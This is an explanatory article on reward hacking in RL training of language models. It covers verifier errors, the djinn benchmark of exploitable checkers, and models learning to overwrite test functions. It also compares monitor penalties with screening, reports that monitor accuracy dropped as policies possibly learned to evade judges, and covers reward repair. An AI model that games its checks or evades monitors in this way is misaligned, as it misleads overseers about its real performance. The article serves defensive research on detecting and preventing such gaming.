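A record of the rewards can't show whether the accepted answers are right. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this by comparing two situations in which the same checker gives the same rewards, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The policy receives the same updates in both and the training logs are identical, so no program that reads only the logs can tell them apart. Plots of length and repetition help because the person reading them can use knowledge of the task that isn't built into the checker.

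They also derive when reward and correctness move in opposite directions. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is

p(1 − q)

If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the average reward grows by 60%, but correctness, p(1 − q), falls from 0.40 to 0.32. In general, correctness falls whenever p times the rate of increase of q exceeds (1 − q) times that of p.

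To escape this limit, Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted answers to find out whether each is correct. They use the wrong ones to estimate which change to the model would make such answers less likely, then remove the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. Acceptance keeps growing as before, so the probability taken from wrong accepted answers goes to correct ones.

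The correction was tested on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker examined only the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter of them were audited.

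These are large effects, but the experiment made gaming unusually easy. Each prompt contained a hint that, when copied, produced a wrong but accepted answer, and 30% of the warm-up examples were such answers. The audits were always right, whereas a human reviewer or a larger test suite would sometimes be wrong. The result shows that a designer doesn't have to audit everything, but it doesn't establish how many audits a realistic task would need.

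An audit can be much smaller if it is used to monitor training rather than correct it. If 100 randomly chosen accepted answers are all correct, the share of wrong answers among all accepted ones is probably below 3%, because a higher share would produce a sample with no errors less than 5% of the time.

### A test set of exploitable checkers

To test a monitor, researchers need tasks where they know exactly what counts as gaming. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, presents djinn, a set of about 750 coding problems built for this purpose. Djinn covers 26 kinds of exploit, with a vulnerable checker for each, and includes one secure checker. The difference between the rewards from the vulnerable and secure checkers measures gaming, although some of it comes from honest attempts with bugs that the vulnerable checker misses.

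EleutherAI found it harder than expected to get models to game these checkers. During reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to do so very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. A reward that one model rarely games may be gamed often by another, so a designer should repeat the checks when changing models.

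Larger models have since learned to game rewards more readily. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding tasks with exploitable rewards. Both models reliably learned to exploit the rewards, and kept doing so in held-out environments built differently from the training environments.

In a follow-up with 1,200 problems, EleutherAI tried to detect a rising tendency to exploit checkers while exploits were still rare. The method starts the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit, then estimates how likely the model was to write those words unprompted. Early in training, the estimates were often thousands of times too low, but their trend correctly predicted which kinds of exploit would become common. The test was easy because it mostly required distinguishing a model fine-tuned on exploits from models that were not.

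The follow-up also found that early exploits looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5% of the 56 successful exploits. That share fell to 16.7% later in training. A monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of intent would therefore miss many of the early exploits.

### Stopping the gaming while training continues

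Some developers try to suppress gaming without fixing the loophole. One group of researchers compared several ways of doing this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 992 medium and hard programming problems. A flaw in the set-up let the model's code replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model tried this 0.09% of the time. In every run without an intervention, it learned to exploit the flaw within about 100 steps, and by the end it did so in 79% of test attempts.

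The researchers compared two uses of a monitor that flags suspicious attempts. A *penalty* subtracts reward from a flagged attempt, while *screening* leaves the attempt out of the update. They also tried *inoculation prompting*, in which they invited the model to use the exploit during training and removed the invitation afterwards. They did three runs of each intervention.

| Intervention | Gaming after training | Real coding performance |
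|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitor, penalty | About 0% | Better than training without the flaw |
| Perfect monitor, screening | 0.9% | Better than training without the flaw |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity, penalty | 0% | Better than with the language-model judge |
| The same classifier, screening | One run in three learned the exploit | Better than with the language-model judge |
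| Language-model judge, penalty | Reduced | Clearly worse |
| Language-model judge, screening | Two runs in three learned the exploit | Clearly worse |
| Inoculation prompting | Varied widely between runs | Some loss |

The perfect monitor had correct information about which programs really passed the tests, so its results are a best case that a developer could not expect to match. The classifier's results are more encouraging, because using it as a penalty prevented gaming even though it was right only about 80% of the time during training. The judge's accuracy fell to about 50%, so it flagged many programs that had not gamed the tests, and the model learned less from them.

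A penalty also has to be large enough. Correct code earned 3 in this experiment and correct formatting another 0.5. If the monitor catches a share m of exploits and subtracts P from each, an exploit earns 3.5 − mP on average, and an honest but wrong program earns 0.5. The exploit pays less only if

P > 3 / m

The researchers set the penalty P to 3, which is enough only if the monitor catches every use of the exploit (m = 1). At m = 0.9, the exploit earned 0.8 on average, and the model learned it in one run with such a monitor. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have punished wrongly flagged programs more heavily.

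A policy may also learn to evade the monitor. In runs where gaming spread despite the classifier or judge, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one run, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. The researchers had too few runs to be sure that this was evasion, but a monitor's accuracy still needs to be checked during training.

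### What to do after finding gaming

The safest response to an exploit is to stop the run, save examples and find out which part of the reward allowed it. If a partial-credit term did, the designer can remove it, gate it or change its formula. If the outcome check did, it needs better tests, stricter comparisons or protection from the agent's code.

Repairing a reward can introduce new errors. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct patch. A language-model judge classified 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. A new test should pass on several correct answers and fail on the exploit before it becomes part of the reward.

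Training should then restart from a checkpoint saved before the exploit began to spread. Continuing from the latest checkpoint is risky, because a policy that nearly always uses the exploit produces few honest attempts for the repaired reward to reinforce. The exploit may have been spreading well before held-out correctness fell, so the plots of behaviour are a better guide for choosing a clean checkpoint. Warm-up data should also be checked for gaming. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which only 1.2% of the warm-up examples contained gaming, yet two of the six models trained on them began gaming within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

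Before the new run, the designer should add the exploit and several variations of it to the set of known wrong answers, then score the whole set again. Penalising only the trick seen in the logs leaves the underlying fault in place, and the policy may switch to another trick, as the critique model did when it moved from padding to repetition. In the programming experiment, screening out every successful exploit did not stop the model from trying to replace the test function, and these attempts became more common during training.

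Gupta and Joshi describe a more thorough repair. Researchers searched for short phrases that made a judge accept wrong answers, then retrained the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false accepts. A new search still found phrases that made the retrained judges accept wrong answers between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so a designer has to search for new exploits after each repair as well as retest the old ones.
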